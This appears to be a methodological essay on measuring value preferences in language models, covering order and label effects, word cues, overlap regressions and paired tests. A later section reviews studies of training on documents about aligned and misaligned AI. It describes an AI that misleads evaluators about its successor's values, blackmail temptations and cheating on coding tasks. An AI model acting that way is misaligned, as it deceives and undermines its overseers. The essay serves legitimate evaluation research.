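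Minder and colleagues write that the rotation cancels the position effect exactly. This is true if being in a given position adds the same amount to either option's log-odds. If being first adds 1.2 to the repair option's log-odds but 0.6 to the replacement option's, the averaged log-odds overstate the stance by 0.3, half the difference. Testing only two orders can't reveal this problem, because any two results fit some combination of a stance and a constant order effect. Rotation also doesn't remove the word effect, because the options keep the same words in every position.

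Sampled answers make the correction harder. In a separate experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the later sum in 100% of prompts that listed it second and 23% of those that listed it first. The plain average is 62%, which the researchers attribute entirely to position. That seems slightly too strong, since the two shares add up to 123% and would add up to 100% if the model chose only by position. But the size of the remaining preference is hard to determine, because a share of 100% has no finite log-odds and a researcher has to add something to the counts first. With 48 prompts in each order, adding half a pick to each count gives an estimate of 85%, and adding a tenth gives 92%.

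### Changing the labels

Showing the options in both orders cancels any bias toward the letter A along with the bias toward the first position, under the same assumption. Repeating the test with other labels partly checks that assumption, because a stance should not depend on whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for the parts of a model that affect its choices between short-term and long-term options. They presented the options in both orders and with seven label schemes: uppercase letters, lowercase letters, Arabic numerals, Roman numerals, the words "One" and "Two", the letters X and Y, and a pair of symbols. Apart from the order and labels, they changed only the instruction that told the model which labels to use.

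They describe this as a control for lexical bias, but it varies only the option labels. "Culture-building and capability development" is worded the same whether it is labeled A or 2. A model that favors the word "development" would show the same apparent preference under all seven schemes, so agreement between schemes is evidence against an effect of the labels, but not against an effect of the words in the options.

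The researchers then averaged the results over the schemes with equal weight. For a preference test, calculating the stance separately for each scheme before averaging is more informative. If six schemes give log-odds near 0.5 and the numerals give −0.4, a reader who sees only the average of 0.37 won't know that the numerals reversed the preference. However, running seven schemes in two orders takes 14 prompts per item, and when the total number of prompts is fixed, adding items usually helps more than adding label schemes. Running all seven schemes on a small sample of items and two on the rest is a reasonable compromise.

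In the experiment with the sums of money, the researchers compared only the labels a/b and x/y. Most models gave the same answer with both pairs when the deadline matched one of the two payment dates. Agreement dropped for several model families when the deadline was between one and five years, where order effects were also generally strongest. Labels may therefore matter most on items where the model has no clear preference, and preference tests probably contain many such items.

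### When training disturbs the answer format

Further training can make a model less likely to answer with a letter, which complicates comparisons with the original model. When Minder and colleagues trained two of their chat models further on chemistry texts, the total probability of the four answer letters fell from 0.60 to 0.14 in one and from 0.86 to 0.12 in the other. Both models became more likely to begin a sentence instead.

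One can still compare the letters, but the comparison may no longer show what the model would choose. When the researchers asked the question in ordinary language and began the answer with "The best course of action is option", the model largely regained its ability to choose between the options. Six other openings had a similar effect, raising the first model's score from 40.1% to between 55.3% and 56.6%.

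Developers who train on value documents could have the same problem, particularly if the documents are continuous prose. A stance may seem to have weakened only because training damaged the model's ability to answer in the required format. It is therefore sensible to report the total probability of the permitted letters alongside the preference, and to use the same answer opening before and after training.

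### Subtracting what the options score without the question

*Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, which became a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also proposes a score that is meant to remove the options' own appeal. The Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ) compares an option x with and without the question Q, where C is whatever the prompt contains about the options:

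NPSQ = [ln P(x | Q, C) − ln P(x | C)] / [−ln P(x | C)]

The numerator is how much the question raises the option's log-probability. The denominator is the largest possible rise, since a probability can't exceed one. An option scores 1 if the question makes it certain and 0 if the question makes no difference. The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

NPSQ handled the irrelevant greetings well. In the format without listed options, it chose them in fewer than 0.17% of items, and accuracy changed by less than 0.05 points. It was less robust in the format with lettered options, where 10.1% of predictions on MMLU still went to the option with an instruction to ignore the others, down from 27.5%. Cho and colleagues attribute part of this to the listed format, in which replacing one option changes the scores of all of them. They also report that Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped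 notably with such options, even under NPSQ.

All three benchmarks in the study have correct answers that depend on the question, so subtracting the options' appeal makes sense there. In a preference item it can remove the preference itself. A model that favours repair may well favour "Repair the kettle rather than replace it" before it has read anything about a kettle. Suppose it gives that option 0.85 without the question and 0.80 with it, perhaps because the question mentions that the kettle is old. Then

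repair: 1 − ln(0.80)/ln(0.85) = −0.37

replace: 1 − ln(0.20)/ln(0.15) = 0.15

NPSQ counts this as a choice of replacement, although the model gives repair four times the probability. When the probabilities of two options add up to one, NPSQ always selects the option whose probability the question raised, even if that option remains much less likely than the other. If the two options are equally likely without the question, there is no baseline difference to correct, and NPSQ gives the same choice as the ordinary score.

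Scoring the full text of each option, without listing the options, doesn't separate preference from word familiarity. Training on documents that favour repair can raise the probability of a sentence recommending it, both because the words have become familiar and because the model has become more inclined to recommend repair. The sentence's score without the question includes both effects, so subtracting that score removes both. Matched or crossed options are better for measuring preference because they cancel the effect of the wording but keep the effect of which side each option supports.

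Researchers can still use a related subtraction for the narrower purpose of measuring how the model responds to a reason. If they present the same matched options after "The kettle has a small fault" and after "The kettle has a serious fault", the difference in log-odds shows how much the size of the fault matters to the model. Any preference between the options that is the same in both cases cancels, including the stance, so the result can supplement an estimate of the stance but not replace it.

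## Checking a finished set of items for remaining word cues

Carefully written items can still contain word cues, as COPA's do with "a" and "was". The easiest way to look for such cues doesn't require a language model.

### Predicting the side from the words

Researchers can label each option with its side and train a bag-of-words classifier on some of the items to recognise repair options. They then use it to score both options in each remaining item and count how often the repair option scores higher. If the words don't reveal the side, this happens about half the time.

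If the classifier is right on 62% of 200 held-out items, its accuracy is about 3.4 standard errors above chance, since the standard error of a share near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.035. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. A model with no stance that followed the same cues would also pick repair 62% of the time, so a measured preference of 65% would be very weak evidence that a model favors repair. The classifier's largest weights show which words to rewrite, such as "today" if the writers made every option to buy sound urgent.

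Failures can be much larger. Membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, needs two sets of texts that differ only in whether the model was trained on them. *SoK* (2024) reports that a bag-of-words classifier separated two sets of books meant for this purpose with an AUC of 0.97. (AUC is the chance that a random text of one kind scores higher than a random text of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) Cutting the first and last tenth of each book to remove template text lowered the AUC only to 0.89. The remaining clues included old formatting and offensive words, which were rarer in the books released online later. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a newer benchmark for the same task, passes the check, with an AUC within 0.02 of 0.50 in every domain.

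How researchers split the items into training and test parts also matters. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether a tool suits a situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room (yes) or a wet one (no). A classifier trained on the dry room and tested on the wet one would learn that "humidifier" means yes and get the test question wrong. To prevent this, they removed every question about a test tool from the training part. Their classifier then had an AUC of 0.498, within the range of 0.485 to 0.524 that it reached with randomly shuffled yes/no labels. Likewise, the congruent and incongruent forms of a choice should stay in the same part, because splitting them can lower the score and hide a real cue. Shuffling the labels is also worth copying, because items that share objects and phrases aren't independent, which makes the simple standard error too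 small.

With 200 items, an observed accuracy of 50% is still compatible with a true accuracy of 56%, so a score near 50% is not automatically a pass. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) set numerical limits in its scripts before scoring and reported the failures too. Six of its comparisons failed with an AUC of about 0.95 because the two sets of texts came from different collections. Comparisons within one collection scored 0.48 to 0.54. A stricter version of the check requires the whole confidence interval to lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Meeting that requirement for accuracy on forced-choice items takes at least 385 held-out items, even if the classifier scores exactly 50%.

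Matched items always pass the bag-of-words check. "Repair the kettle rather than replace it" and its reverse contain the same words equally often, so the classifier gives both the same score and its accuracy is 50%, whatever cues the word order contains. Researchers therefore need further features. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) uses four text-only classifiers, which cover single words, word pairs, runs of three to five characters, and hand-picked surface statistics. Each is trained on four fifths of the texts and tested on the remaining fifth, and this is repeated until every fifth has been tested.

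Word pairs will nearly always reveal which side a matched option takes, though. Whichever verb comes first, "than replace" appears only in the options for repair, so a classifier that uses word pairs will soon get every item right. Writers cannot prevent this entirely, because the options have to express their sides somehow. Testing narrow features one at a time is more useful. The opening verb, the last verb and the length, for example, should each predict the side about half the time. Training on items with "rather than" and testing on items with other connecting words shows whether the classifier's success depends on that one phrase.

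Crossed items also fail the full check, because "buy" and "new" appear in every option for replacement. For these items, the classifier should use only the words the writer meant to cross. If it then scores above 50%, the crossing is incomplete.

### Options without the question

Success without the question is suspicious in a test of knowledge, as with the models that Cao and colleagues tested, but it is expected in a preference item, because the options state the two positions in full. A capable model asked to find the option that favours repair should find it without reading about the kettle, and a model with a stance on repair may also pick it. It would be more worrying if a model couldn't tell the sides apart, because that would suggest it can't read the items.

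An options-only test therefore shows a word cue only if the reader can't understand what the options mean. A bag-of-words classifier comes close, because it can't tell how "rather than" affects the words around it. Researchers can also partly hide the meaning from the tested model by listing each option's words in alphabetical order. If the model still picks the repair side about as often, the words are enough to produce the preference. This doesn't prove that the model ignores word order when it has it, because it may have guessed the original sentence from words like "buy" and "new". The test is useless for matched items, because their two lists are identical.

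### Overlap with the training text

A classifier trained on the items finds only cues that recur in them. The tested model may have learned other associations from the value documents. If researchers have these documents, they can measure the word overlap between each option and the documents, then check whether the model tends to choose the options with more overlap.

One score is the average log frequency of the option's words in the documents. Another is the share of its two-word or three-word phrases that occur there. The choice of score can matter a lot. Kim and colleagues checked whether several scores rank three training corpora in the same order as the accuracy of models trained on them. Their own score, the unigram cross-entropy, matched the accuracy order on all nine tasks. Three alternatives did so on seven, and TF–IDF similarity, which gives rarer words more weight, on only one.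 The study ranked corpora rather than options, but it is a good reason to choose the score before looking at the results.

The regression is then

log-odds of picking repair = S + w·d

where d is the repair option's overlap with the documents minus the replacement option's. The intercept S estimates the stance when both options overlap with the documents equally. If d takes only the values +1 and −1, the regression reduces to the calculation for crossed items.

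Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used this approach for length. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and it tends to favour longer answers. They predicted the judge's choices from the chatbot's identity, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, and then set the length difference to zero. Before this correction, asking the baseline model for concise or detailed answers moved its score between 22.9% and 64.3%. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

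Their model flattens the effect of large length differences, because extra length matters less and less, and the same may be true of extra overlap. It also puts a weak penalty on the length coefficient, so that ambiguous variation is attributed to the chatbot's identity first. This was meant to stop developers from gaming the benchmark by cutting off poor answers. In a preference test, a similar penalty on the overlap coefficient would attribute ambiguous variation to the stance, whereas a cautious researcher would want to attribute it to overlap.

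### When the intercept misleads

The intercept is least reliable when few items have equal overlap. Suppose the repair option always overlaps more with the documents. The model picks it in 70% of items with d = 0.2 and in 85% of items with d = 0.6. A straight line through the two log-odds gives

w = (1.735 − 0.847)/0.4 = 2.22

S = 0.847 − 0.2 × 2.22 = 0.40

or 60% for repair. But if the word effect grows with the square root of d, the same data give S = −0.36, or 41%. The model then favours replacement, and no item in the set can decide between the two answers. Some items should therefore have d near zero, and some should have it below zero.

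The length correction has the same weakness. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction needs both long and short answers from every chatbot, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. The researchers suspect that this distorted the result for a model whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), concise answers from GPT-4 won 10.8% of comparisons according to people, 16.0% according to the uncorrected judge and 35.2% after the correction. The correction also moved the result further from the human one for two other kinds of answer. That paper promotes a rival method, and people may have good reasons to prefer fuller answers, so a result at equal length need not match their verdict. Still, the correction moved the estimate for concise answers by about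 19 points, which is a large change to come from a regression.

Errors in the overlap score can also make a model with no stance appear to have one. Suppose such a model's log-odds rise by 2 for each unit of real familiarity, and the repair option leads by half a unit on average, so the average log-odds are 1. If random error makes up 30% of the variance in the overlap score, the estimated effect per unit falls to about 1.4, and the intercept becomes 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The model then seems to favour repair 57% of the time. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found in simulations that imperfect measures often lead to such false findings. The error rate was highest, in some cases near 100%, with large samples and moderately reliable measures. Adding items would only make the researcher more certain of the 0.3. Choosing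 items so that d averages zero helps much more, because an error in the slope then hardly moves the intercept.

The regression can also remove part of a real stance. The word "repair" probably appears most often in the documents' strongest arguments for repairing things, such as passages about kitchen appliances. If training produced a stronger stance on appliances than on shoes, the appliance items would have both high word overlap and a real preference, and the regression would attribute the effects of both to the words. Comparing items within the same topic reduces this problem.

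### Remembered phrases

A model can still recall a whole phrase when the words are matched. If "Repair the kettle rather than replace it" is close to a slogan in the documents and the reverse never occurs, the model may pick the repair side because it recalls the phrase, and neither single-word overlap nor the bag-of-words classifier will detect this.

Researchers should therefore list every run of words that the documents share with one option but not the other. Contamination studies often look for long runs, and *OLMo-Detect* uses runs of 13 words. A kettle option has only seven words, so a 13-word search would never find a match. Runs of three to five words are more suitable.

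The set should also include paraphrases that the model has not seen, such as "Mending the kettle is wiser than discarding it" and "Discarding the kettle is wiser than mending it". These options still match each other, but they avoid the documents' verbs and usual construction. Suppose the stance is 1.2 (77%) on items with trained phrases and 0.3 (57%) on unseen paraphrases. Most of the apparent preference then depends on the documents' wording, and only the 0.3 is evidence of a stance that carries over to new wording.

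Such a drop doesn't prove that the model recalled a phrase, because it may instead have failed to connect "mending" with what it learned about repair. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's internal representation of a sentence is closer to a paraphrase or to a misleading sentence that shares many of its words. In both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, it is sometimes closer to the misleading sentence. The study measures representations rather than choices, but it suggests that a paraphrase isn't always equivalent for a model. The comprehension question for matched items helps here too.

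### Putting the trained word where it is wrong

If training has made a word attractive in itself, the model may choose it even where it makes no sense. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) looked for a similar effect after teaching eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training text contained ten paraphrases of each fact and none of the test questions.

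The researchers then asked questions such as whether Hoibalbali, an invented drug, cures malaria. They chose real diseases for this control because the right answer is clear, whereas nobody can say whether an invented drug cures an invented disease. They put each question in an affirming and a denying form, asking once whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect. A model that always replies "True" or always replies "False" therefore gets one of the two right. With the affirming form alone, a model that always replied "False" would have answered every malaria question correctly.

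Accuracy on the control questions stayed close to its starting level while the models learned the invented facts, so they had evidently not come to treat Hoibalbali as a cure for everything. But the researchers had chosen learning rates and batch sizes partly based on accuracy on the control questions, so the result shows that models can learn such an association without overgeneralizing it, but not that they usually do.

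When Dong and colleagues asked whether using a tool was wise, most models seemed reluctant to use it. They then reversed the question, asking whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "No" meant using it. A preference for the word "No" explained most of the reluctance in four of the 16 models tested this way, while the other 12 remained reluctant.

For the repair documents, one could ask about a carton of milk that has gone off and offer "Repair it" and "Throw it away":

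| How the model chooses | What should the owner do? | Which would be a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| It reads the question | Throw it away | Repair it |
| It favours the word "repair" | Repair it | Repair it |
| It picks the sensible act whatever the question | Throw it away | Throw it away |

"Which would be a mistake?" is safer than "What should the owner not do?", since many models overlook "not".

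Researchers should compare log-odds before and after training, because a substantial shift may not show up in accuracy, as happened with the Stroop-style prompts. But a shift on spoiled milk may not be the same size on kettles, so the control is more reliable for detecting a word effect than for measuring its size.

### Keeping the items answerable

Minder and colleagues also checked that the items of ConstitutionEval, their test of constitution-following, were still answerable once the cues were gone. They gave a judge model the constitution and each item, with the options in three rotations. An item passed if the judge picked the same option every time. Between 98% and 100% of the items passed, both when first written and after revision.

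This open-book check shows that the constitution determines the answer, but an item could still depend on the constitution's wording. The researchers guarded against this by requiring Qwen3.6-27B, the larger model that screened the revisions, to find the right option in all three rotations. This model had not been trained on the constitution. They take its success as evidence that the wrong options violate a more general principle that a careful reader can detect.

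Three of the co-authors also judged 20 items each. They could search the constitution but could not see the expected answer, and they agreed with it in all 60 cases. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because 60 agreements would still occur about one time in twenty if reviewers disagreed with 5% of all items. No item had two reviewers, and none of the reviewers came from outside the project.

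For a preference item, the equivalent of the constitution is a statement of one side, such as "Owners should repair things when the fault is small". A judge given this statement should pick the repair option in both display orders, and when given the opposite statement it should pick the other option. The check needs both statements because a judge that already favors repair would pick the repair option without using the first one.

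The researchers also gave 240 of the items to two strong models without the constitution in the prompt. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose the expected action in 94.2% of cases and Gemma-4-26B-A4B in 92.9%. On the third of the sample that was hardest for a small model, they scored 92.5% and 85.0%, respectively. With the constitution, the Qwen model's overall score rose to 98.3%.

These results support using the items to test whether a model can recognise good conduct, but a high score is weak evidence that the model learned a value from the constitution. A model can score about 94% without reading the constitution, presumably because the document's rules on honesty, consent and manipulation overlap with what models learn elsewhere. A developer who trained a strong model on the constitution and then measured 94% would have no reason to attribute the score to that training, and even a perfect score would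 be only about six points higher.

The guard may have raised these scores a little, since the higher score comes from a model closely related to Qwen3.6-27B. But 405 of the 678 items were accepted as first written and did not have to pass the guard, so selection is unlikely to be the main reason for the scores.

Each preference item should therefore be checked separately for whether a reader can tell which side each option takes and whether it leaves room for change, meaning the untrained model doesn't already pick one side almost every time. ConstitutionEval leaves more room with small models, since the 3-billion-parameter models that Minder and colleagues trained scored near 67% on it.

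### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, Minder and colleagues compare them with McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the models differ. In this invented example with 200 items, the trained model picks repair in 69% and the untrained one in 61%:

| | Untrained model picks repair | Untrained model picks replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model picks repair | 110 | 28 |
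| Trained model picks replacement | 12 | 50 |

The models disagree on 40 items. If training had changed nothing, each direction of disagreement would be equally likely, so about 20 items should fall in each cell. The difference between 28 and 12, divided by its standard error, is

(28 − 12)/√(28 + 12) = 2.53

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. Treating the two shares as independent samples gives only 1.7 standard errors, and their 95% intervals overlap. The paired test is more sensitive here because it leaves out the 160 items on which the models agree.

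McNemar's test can't show why the models differ. If training makes a model pick repair more often on congruent items and less often, by the same amount, on incongruent ones, the two changes cancel and the pooled test detects no difference. Researchers should therefore run the test separately on each kind of item. The test also treats items as independent, so ten rewordings of the same choice should not count as ten items.

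A report on a finished set should include:

- the classifier's score on held-out items, the features it used, the range it reached with shuffled labels, and the pass limit, fixed in advance;
- how the researchers scored overlap with the training text, how many items have nearly equal overlap, and both the intercept and the slope;
- the stance on items with trained phrases and, separately, on unseen paraphrases;
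- the log-odds on wrong-context items before and after training, in the affirming and the denying form;
- the share of items that a judge could read correctly, and the score of models that never saw the value documents;
- for each comparison of two models, the number of items on which they differ in each direction.

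## Reading results from models trained on texts about values

Developers who train models on documents about values usually test them with answer options that differ in wording, so word recognition could contribute to the scores. The possible effect depends on both the training text and the options. Some experiments vary the training text in ways that control for word recognition, even though the wording of their options isn't matched.

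### Opposite documents about the same scenarios

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on 4,174 two-option questions about AI conduct. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned option, depending on whether its training also included documents in which an AI takes the aligned or the misaligned action. Only the article questions have matching documents.

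| Added documents | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Aligned, throughout training | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Misaligned, throughout training | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned, in a short final stage | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Misaligned, in a short final stage | 73.5% | 67.9% |

Misaligned documents probably also affect questions that are not close to what the model has read, although the third row alone could suggest otherwise. In the last row, such documents in a final stage raised the textbook score by 28 points.

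In the paper's main example, an AI is designing its successor. The aligned option makes the successor "genuinely aligned" with the official specification, even though the AI's own preferences may disappear. The misaligned option gives the successor the AI's own values while making it look to evaluators as if the successor follows the specification. The two options have a Jaccard index of 0.31. Words that appear in only one option include "genuinely" and "goals" (aligned) and "evaluators" and "continuity" (misaligned).

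The documents for this scenario contain words from both options, whichever action the AI takes. The sample document in which the AI follows the specification also mentions evaluators and continuity, and the sample in which the AI does not follow it also mentions genuine alignment and the official goals. Tice and colleagues had told the models that wrote the documents to explain why the AI took one action and not the other, without quoting either option. A model that only recognized words would therefore respond similarly to training on either set of documents, but the two sets moved the final-stage models' choices in opposite directions.

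The arithmetic of the love/hate comparison gives a rough idea of the sizes. Suppose any document about these scenarios shifts the log-odds of the aligned option by c, whatever the AI in it does, and the AI's action adds or subtracts v:

aligned documents: c + v

misaligned documents: c − v

| Documents and questions | c | v |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training, article | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Throughout training, textbook | 1.16 | 1.18 |
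| Final stage, article | 1.63 | 2.86 |
| Final stage, textbook | 1.76 | 2.93 |

Word recognition is most likely to show up in c. If both sets of documents make "report" and "oversight" familiar, and these words appear mostly in aligned options, training on either set will push the model toward those options. But c could also come from the model understanding the scenarios better. Word recognition can contribute to v only through words that one set uses more often than the other, and aligned documents probably say more about transparency and safety. Tice and colleagues released the documents, so other researchers could count these words. The estimates of c and v are crude, because they come from average shares, and small changes in a share near 1% shift the log-odds a lot.

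After chat training, c can outweigh v. When prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model without added documents picked the misaligned article option in 33.5% of cases. That fell to 9.3% with aligned documents throughout training and 20.9% with misaligned ones, which gives c = 1.12 and v = 0.47. Even documents about misaligned AI therefore made the model pick the misaligned option less often. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. For documents added in the final stage, v was still larger than c (0.98 against 0.60).

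The similar values of v for the two kinds of question suggest that recall of near-copies explains little of the effect. A general vocabulary of good conduct could still explain it, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, probably with the same habits of wording.

In 40 of the paper's sample items, "since" appears in 25 misaligned options and only one aligned option, while "even though" or "even if" appears in 12 aligned options and no misaligned ones. This is probably because Claude was told to make the misaligned options look appealing and so gave them a justification, while the aligned options often mention a cost. A model that avoided "since", preferred "even though" or "even if", and otherwise guessed would pick the aligned option in about 85% of the 40 items. This rule was derived from the same items it is scored on, so it would probably do worse on new ones. The pattern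 is still a reason to run a bag-of-words classifier on the full set, and to give both options a reason and a cost.

Tice and colleagues also trained models on fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about the test scenarios did. The researchers acknowledge that the similarity between those documents and the test questions may be the main cause of the difference. Stories also contain many tokens of plot and scenery, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

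In the paper's two validation checks, GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned option in under 1% of cases when acting as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and in 99% when told to choose as a misaligned AI would. This is good evidence that a strong model can tell which option is misaligned. It is weak evidence about how a 6.9-billion-parameter model chooses, because that model could reach the same answers by following the cue words.

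For the second check, the researchers fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All the models then picked misaligned options substantially more often. These texts presumably share few words with questions about AI oversight, so word overlap probably doesn't explain the increase. Part of it could come from the models answering more randomly, which would push a low share of misaligned answers towards 50%. Neither check changes the wording of the options.

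### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of these documents on a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that produces an assistant. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

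The three copies ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions. Closeness to the training text therefore seems to have mattered more here than in the small models.

In chat tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same, with two exceptions. The aligned-document copy did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, and the misaligned-document copy did better on a benchmark of difficult tradeoffs affecting human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the copy without documents on every chat test. In the terms used above, c was positive and v was close to zero. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more salient to the model.

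In the last group of tests, the models had to act, for example by attempting coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The three copies' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

A model that only recognizes words from the documents would show this pattern, with a clear effect on options that use the documents' vocabulary and none in coding tasks. But so would a model with a real but narrow stance, or one whose stance reinforcement learning has overridden. The coding tasks differ from the questions in topic, format and difficulty as well as wording, so the loss of the effect can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Rewriting the original questions so that their options share vocabulary would change little besides the words.

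### The same reflections at different times

Minder and colleagues control the training text more strictly. They inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of their pretraining documents, each commenting on the text in light of a constitution. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another trained on the same reflections only at the end. Both models trained on the same set of tokens and then had the same chat training, so every value word in one model's training data was also in the other's.

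The models differed considerably on AIRiskDilemmas, a benchmark of 10,399 dilemmas whose scenarios the training didn't target. Labels show which values an action favors and whether it involves a risky behavior, such as deception or power-seeking. The score is how often a model picks a risky action when at least one is available.

The model with early reflections made the risky choice 19 percentage points less often than the model with late reflections and 18 points less often than a model without any, so the late reflections brought no improvement. On the hard third of ConstitutionEval, the researchers' own test of constitution-following, the model with early reflections scored 14 points higher than the model with late ones.

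Word recognition alone doesn't easily explain these gaps. If familiarity with "disclose" were enough to make a model pick "Disclose AI identity", the late reflections should have helped too, and perhaps more, because the model had read them more recently. They did make the model better than the early one at resisting attempts to talk it into harmful answers. The experiment can't rule out that early training builds stronger associations between words, but that explanation involves more than how often a model has seen a word.

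Documents seen late in training had the largest effects in the study by Tice and colleagues, whereas here only reflections seen early in training helped with the dilemmas. This may be because recent exposure helps most when the test closely resembles the training text, but the studies differ in too many other ways to test this idea.

The advantage of early reflections on AIRiskDilemmas also depended on the chat data. It appeared when Minder and colleagues rewrote the answers in the style and values of the reflections, but not when they used the original answers. The rewritten answers reintroduced both the reflections' vocabulary and their values, so either could explain this result. The advantage over the model without reflections also shrank to about 2 points when the models had only 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on a fifth of the text.

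The early model also ranked values differently, putting truthfulness and justice first, while the models without early reflections put learning and creativity first. These rankings depend on value labels that a language model assigned to the actions. Two reviewers, both copies of Claude Opus 4.8, checked all 12,130 risk labels and judged 42.8% correct, 40.4% borderline and 16.8% wrong. Minder and colleagues therefore report risk results only for correctly labeled dilemmas. The order of the models was the same with the original labels, so the mistakes probably don't explain the gap. The audit covered only the risk labels, so the accuracy of the value labels is unknown.

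### Knowing the words, stating the value and acting on it

A model can know the words of a value document and say that it agrees with them, yet act differently. Baines and colleagues measured knowledge, stated agreement and behavior separately in an experiment where a model has to choose one of five trading ships for a route. The model first read 190 million tokens about a charter on how dispatchers should choose. It then trained on 8,192 example choices in which the right ship under the charter was also the most profitable one.

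In new cases where following the charter meant passing up the profitable ship, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by cases in which the dispatcher violates the charter to take the profitable ship, that share fell to 13%. The paper gives two sizes for these replacements, 45,000 and 80,000 tokens, but both are tiny compared with 190 million.

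The collapse is less surprising given that the other 8,028 examples fit both motives and only the 164 distinguish between them. "Take the profitable ship" fits all the examples, while "follow the charter" fails on 2% of them. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. After reading about profit-seeking dispatchers, a model took the profitable ship 92% of the time, but 46% when 2% of its examples favored the charter.

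In chat, the two charter-trained models' answers showed about equal knowledge of the charter's clauses and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about equally often. The table shows the three measures side by side.

| What the test measures | Ambiguous examples only | With 2% for profit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the clauses | About the same | About the same |
| Saying that rules come before profit | About the same | About the same |
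| Choosing the charter's ship | 90% | 13% |

After the 2%-of-profit examples, the model also followed the charter less as the charter's ship became more expensive. Word recognition can't explain this, since only a price had changed.

This affects how to read forced-choice items about values. Given "Put the charter before profit" and "Put profit before the charter", both models would presumably pick the first option, because that is what they say in chat. The options use the same words, so the result would be good evidence of what the models endorse, but it would be misleading about what one of them does with ships. Developers who care about conduct need items in which the model has to make the decision itself, given the facts relevant to each motive.

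Something similar may apply to a result from Minder and colleagues. They removed every chat example that cited a particular article of their constitution, then asked questions that called for it. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model without reflections never did. The citations must therefore come from pretraining. But citing an article is closer to knowing and stating a value than to acting on it.

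Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appear in the charter documents but not in the example choices. Training on these documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B. When they replaced all documents that showed dispatchers applying the two rules with the same number of tokens describing the rules in general terms, the gain shrank in both models. The descriptions presumably used much of the same vocabulary, so the effect of the demonstrations seems to come from more than their vocabulary.

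### Moving a preference without its word

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, kept the relevant word out of the training text. They told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, that it loved dolphins and thought about them all the time, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about things like microscopes and software updates. Filters discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained dolphin-related words. They trained a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

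When asked for its favorite animal in 50 different ways, the dolphin teacher's student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student whose teacher had no special instructions. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, though the result for owls was not statistically significant. The training text contained hardly any trace of the animal. For example, "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's.

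In a second experiment, the teacher paraphrased insults, such as the claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. Its student still named dolphins 18.1 percentage points more often than the comparison student did, and the gap for eagles was 12.8 points. The comparison student was also trained on thousands of insults about dolphins. It named dolphins in 34.4% of answers, compared with 31.8% before training, but this difference could be due to chance.

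Gisler and colleagues conclude that frequent mention alone doesn't make a model favor an animal. That is probably right, though the insults could have lowered the share by as much as the mentions raised it. The result for eagles, 14.0% before training and 13.5% after, makes such an exact balance less likely.

These results are evidence that a measured preference can change without any overlap between the training text and the answer. They don't establish that the student came to like dolphins, because the test's answer is the word "dolphin" and the paraphrases may have carried an association with that word rather than an attitude toward the animal. Kim and Choi found that the animal's name in a judge's prompt mattered more than whether the judge loved or hated it. Repeating the experiment with a teacher that thinks about dolphins all the time but dislikes them would help to distinguish the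 two explanations. The teacher and student were also copies of one small model, and only two of the five animals showed a strong effect.

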